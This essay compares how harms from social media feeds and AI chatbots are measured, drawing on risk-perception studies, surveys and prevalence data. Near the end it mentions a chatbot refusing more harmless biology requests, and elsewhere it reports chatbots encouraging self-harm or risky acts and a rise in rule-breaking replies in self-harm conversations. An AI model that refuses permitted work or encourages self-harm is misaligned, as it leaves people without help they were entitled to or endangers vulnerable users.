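People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet ones that killed about as many people or more. For example, they thought floods killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed nine times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage was partly responsible, because the local paper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides. Telling people about these sources of error did not improve their answers.

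Later evidence supports only half of that account. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data along with similar data from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but only in the American data did people clearly overestimate deaths from those causes. Across the three datasets, people's estimates followed the deaths they could recall among friends, relatives and acquaintances, with no reliable link to media coverage. The two newer samples had only 45 and 85 people, and Pachur compared rankings of causes, which can miss smaller errors. Still, someone who has read a dozen articles about chatbots and suicide may not overestimate how common such deaths are. Pachur's results concern estimates of frequency, not how risky something feels, so the articles could frighten that reader anyway.

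A similar test for moderation would need counts of matching harms from feeds and chatbots, such as encouragement of self-harm, in the same population over the same period. The same people would then have to estimate those counts and say how far they trust each company. The estimates would be easy to collect, but the counts do not exist. Doctors and coroners certify deaths, but nobody keeps a register of people harmed by a feed or a chatbot. Without a count, nobody can say who is right when opinions differ, as they do in Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), which reports that 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% thought the opposite.

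The closest existing test concerns social media users. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), participants guessed that about 41% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months, but the recorded share was 3.1%. In a separate task, they were good at identifying the comments that software had classed as toxic, so they had not misunderstood the definition.

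But the size of the error depends on how "toxic" is defined. The 3.1% covers accounts with a comment that the software predicted nine in ten readers would find toxic. If the threshold is lowered to five in ten, the share rises to 33.1%, and the public's guess is only 8 points too high. Learning the true figure improved people's mood and made them less likely to think Americans' morals were declining, but it did not increase their general trust in other people. Lee, Neumann and colleagues did not ask about trust in Reddit, and nobody has run an equivalent test for chatbots.

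### Surveys of people's own experiences

Researchers can also ask people directly about harm they have experienced. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California has surveyed the same national panel of US adults about both social media and AI. For its social media index, the Center asks users of each platform whether, in the past 28 days, they have witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively, and whether they have seen content they consider "bad for the world". By January 2025, 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users said they had seen such content, the highest rates among the 16 services covered, according to Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*.

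In the AI index's October 2023 survey, 51% of chatbot users said they found AI applications at least somewhat harmful, according to *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences*. When they explained their answers, they mainly described lost jobs, cheating at school and false information. A person who has never had a bad experience with ChatGPT could therefore call it harmful because it might replace their colleagues. The 51% can't be compared with the 33% because it measures opinions about a product, not reports of something seen in the past month.

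The social media index allows a rough check within one industry. X had the highest rate of content that users considered bad for the world, and in 2024 it also had a worse reputation score than Meta or TikTok's owner. Distrust may therefore follow experience to some extent when people know the platforms well. But someone who dislikes X's owner might both rate X poorly and notice more objectionable content there.

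The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025) covers both technologies in one survey, but its questions were about how they affect people's beliefs. After using AI, 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs and 4.8% felt less certain. AI was about a third as likely as social media to make people doubt their beliefs. Greater certainty could be harmful if the belief is a delusion and helpful if it is a correct diagnosis.

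Surveys of teenagers come closer to counting harm, but they too measure it differently for each technology. *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 from the panel that the Neely Center uses, and found that 9.6% had come across content encouraging self-harm online in the previous four weeks. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports a separate survey of 3,466 teenagers, in which between 13% and 19% said a chatbot had encouraged them to do various harmful things, including risky or illegal acts and self-harm.

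The university's summary gives no time limit for these experiences and is inconsistent about whom the results describe. It reports that 47.1% had experienced at least one of 13 risks, but applies this figure both to teenagers who had used chatbots and to all those surveyed. Since 60.2% had used a chatbot, about 28% of all the teenagers had experienced a risk if the figure describes only users, and about 78% of users had if it describes everyone surveyed. Asking chatbot users the same four-week questions about self-harm, harassment and sleep would give researchers comparable rates.

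### The two records side by side

The same harm can look large or small depending on how it is measured. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*.

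The table sets out some of the best available figures for each technology. They come mainly from Meta, Instagram's 2021 user survey and OpenAI.

| Measure | Feeds | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Per view or reply | 0.20–0.21% of Facebook views were of graphic violence (Q2 2026) | About 0.02% of replies forecast to mishandle mental health, before filtering (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Per weekly user | 8.4% of Instagram users aged 13–15 saw self-harm or a threat of it (2021) | 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning (2025) |
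| Per hour of use | No published figure | No published figure |
| In total | Up to 126 million Americans reached by Russian trolls before the 2016 election | About 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of suicidal planning (2025); at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women from Grok in nine days |

No row compares equivalent measures. The 8.4% is the share of teenagers who saw something, whereas the 0.15% is the share of users who needed help, many of whom ChatGPT may have helped, so the ratio of 56 between them is meaningless. The data on feeds also have gaps where public concern is high. Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for bullying.

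Even with comparable figures, the ranking could change with the denominator. Suppose researchers have agreed on a definition of harmful content and measured it on one feed and one chatbot. The numbers below are invented.

| | Feed | Chatbot | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of views or replies | 0.05% | 0.3% | Chatbot |
| Views or replies per user each week | 2,100 | 40 | – |
| Harmful items per user each week | 1.05 | 0.12 | Feed |
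| Hours of use each week | 7 | 0.5 | – |
| Harmful items per hour | 0.15 | 0.24 | Chatbot |
| Weekly users | 100 million | 1 billion | – |
| Harmful items in total each week | 105 million | 120 million | Chatbot |

The chatbot is six times worse per reply, but the feed is almost nine times worse per user, because people see far more posts than chatbot replies. Each row suits a different decision. An engineer testing a new filter needs the share of replies that are harmful. A parent deciding how a child should spend the next hour needs the hourly rate, and one deciding whether the child should have an account needs the rate per user. A regulator with a small staff might start with the totals. People may disagree about which technology is more dangerous because they are making different decisions.

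### Severity and cause

Counting harmful items also treats an insult and an encouragement to suicide as equal. A fuller estimate would multiply three things:

added harm = harmful items × average severity × share of the harm that would not have happened anyway

In the invented example, suppose a harmful reply does five times as much damage as a harmful post, because it answers one person's situation. The feed is still worse per user, with a score of 1.05 against the chatbot's 0.60. Now suppose 40% of the feed's harm and 80% of the chatbot's would not have happened without the technology. The scores fall to 0.42 for the feed and 0.48 for the chatbot, so the chatbot is now worse. Nobody has measured how severe the harm is, or how much of it would not have happened otherwise, well enough for either technology to replace these guesses.

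The severity of harm from social media and chatbots is hard to compare because the evidence for each was collected differently. In an earlier wave of the Neely survey, 26.75% of US adults said something on social media had affected them negatively in the past 28 days, according to *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months*. Politics was the most common subject and annoyance the most common effect, so most of these harms were probably mild. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm linked to chatbots, some from partners and relatives. These harms were grave and included deaths by suicide, but people chose to submit the reports, so the reports can't show how common such cases are.

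Researchers know more about the effects of social media feeds. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, present seven lines of evidence, including surveys of teenagers, parents and teachers, and companies' internal documents. The strongest evidence about cause comes from experiments in which people cut down on social media and from natural experiments such as Facebook's gradual spread through American colleges. Critics dispute how much harm these show. Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* argues that a 2026 Pew survey of teenagers' own experiences undermines Haidt's case. But teenagers can misjudge an app's effect on them in either direction, so a survey is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment.

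For chatbots, the main randomised evidence on wellbeing is the four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was too short and too small to detect rare crises. The size of any effect from chatbots is therefore unknown, while stronger evidence on feeds points to an average effect that seems small. A lawmaker could easily assume that feeds do more harm because their harm is better documented.

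The hardest part of measuring harm is estimating what would have happened without the chatbot. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had a billion weekly users, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year at that rate, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have discussed their feelings with it, and their families would find the conversations. A chatbot that persuaded some users to seek help would save lives, but reporters couldn't identify the people saved. Reported cases can show that a chatbot behaved terribly in a particular conversation, but not whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

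The same problem arises with feeds. Lee, Lim and colleagues found that 9.6% of teenagers had come across encouragement to self-harm online, and 5.1% had come across it offline. The difference doesn't isolate the internet's effect, because some teenagers who saw it online might otherwise have heard it from a classmate. For unwanted sexual images the difference was much larger (13.5% online and 2.0% offline), so the internet probably accounts for more of that exposure.

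### Reasons for distrust despite low measured harm

It can still be reasonable to trust AI safeguards less than feed moderation even if the safeguards have done less harm so far. Suppose that a feed is known to cause 40 serious harms a year. The best guess for a chatbot is 10, but the evidence is so thin that there is a 5% chance the true figure is 1,000. The expected number for the chatbot is then:

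(0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × 1,000) = 59.5

It is reasonable to worry more about the chatbot, even though it is very likely the safer of the two. This conclusion depends on the 5% chance of 1,000 harms. If that chance were 1%, the chatbot's expected number of harms would be about 20, which is lower than the feed's.

A past record is also less informative about a product that changes quickly. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke its rules almost tripled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Someone who had come to trust GPT-5.4 had little reason to expect this. Social media feeds can change suddenly too, as Meta's did in January 2025. But AI failures can also do more damage as models become more capable, for example by helping a beginner make a virus, a risk people don't generally expect from a better recommender system.

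Outsiders also have few ways to check what AI companies say about their safeguards. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* from Virginia's technology commission concludes that, with social media, companies' voluntary commitments did little, science alone came too slowly to guide policy, and a lack of public data delayed action. Someone who remembers that history could reasonably withhold trust from an AI company without believing its chatbot is dangerous. Many people seem to judge the two separately. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 55% trusted AI chatbots, while about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

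But these lessons come from social media companies, so they are hardly a reason to trust those companies more. Researchers can't freely inspect Meta's sampling or demotions either, so secrecy is a reason to be wary of both industries. Only the speed of change and the possible severity of rare failures are reasons to be warier of AI.

### Whether public fears should guide policy

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that governments should be slow to act on public alarm, and that expert agencies should weigh costs and benefits first. In 1999 he and the economist Timur Kuran described "availability cascades", in which people repeat a fear because others are repeating it, and each repetition makes the fear seem better founded. Politicians then compete to respond. One of their examples was Alar, a chemical that American apple growers used. After a 1989 television report linked it to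 cancer in children, apple sales collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew the chemical. Kuran and Sunstein thought the danger had been greatly exaggerated.

Misplaced fear can cause deaths. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year.

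Applied to moderation, Sunstein's argument implies that regulators could spend too much effort on the harms that make the most frightening stories. Lost sleep may be one of the harms they neglect, because it is as undramatic as diabetes. In Lee, Lim and colleagues' survey, 42.8% of teenage TikTok users said the app had disrupted their sleep, and no rule on individual posts or replies would prevent that. Discussing lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides, Techdirt similarly argues that treating suicide as a technology problem hides the social conditions behind it and can make prevention less effective. This is a fair warning about priorities, but a death can have several causes, and an unsafe reply is one that a company can fix.

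Slovic helped document the public's errors in 1978 and later became one of the best-known defenders of its judgement. He argued that people mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths. In his research, people rated nuclear power as very risky even though they thought it killed few people in an ordinary year. They also considered possible catastrophes and whether those exposed had any choice. In 2006 Slovic, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and others criticised Sunstein. They argued that people's fears partly express their values, so experts who dismiss those fears as errors may be imposing their own values. Sunstein replied that people are often wrong about the facts, and that a government should not act on a mistake just because many people share it.

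Pachur's results weaken one part of Sunstein's case, because they suggest that publicity distorts people's estimates less than he and many others assumed. But a cascade can occur without mistaken estimates. Officials may act because a subject is in the news and voters are upset, even if every voter knows that the harm is rare. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that even experts may make the same errors as everyone else when they rely on memory and common sense, and there are so few data on chatbots that experts often have little else to rely on.

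The disagreement matters less for questions of fact than for questions that involve values. To find out how often a chatbot mishandles conversations about suicide, a good sample of those conversations would be more reliable than a poll. But how many harmless requests a chatbot should refuse in order to stop one harmful request is partly a question of values. In biology, for example, GPT-6 Astra stops more harmful requests than its predecessor but also refuses more harmless ones. Experts can estimate the size of that trade-off, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is worthwhile.
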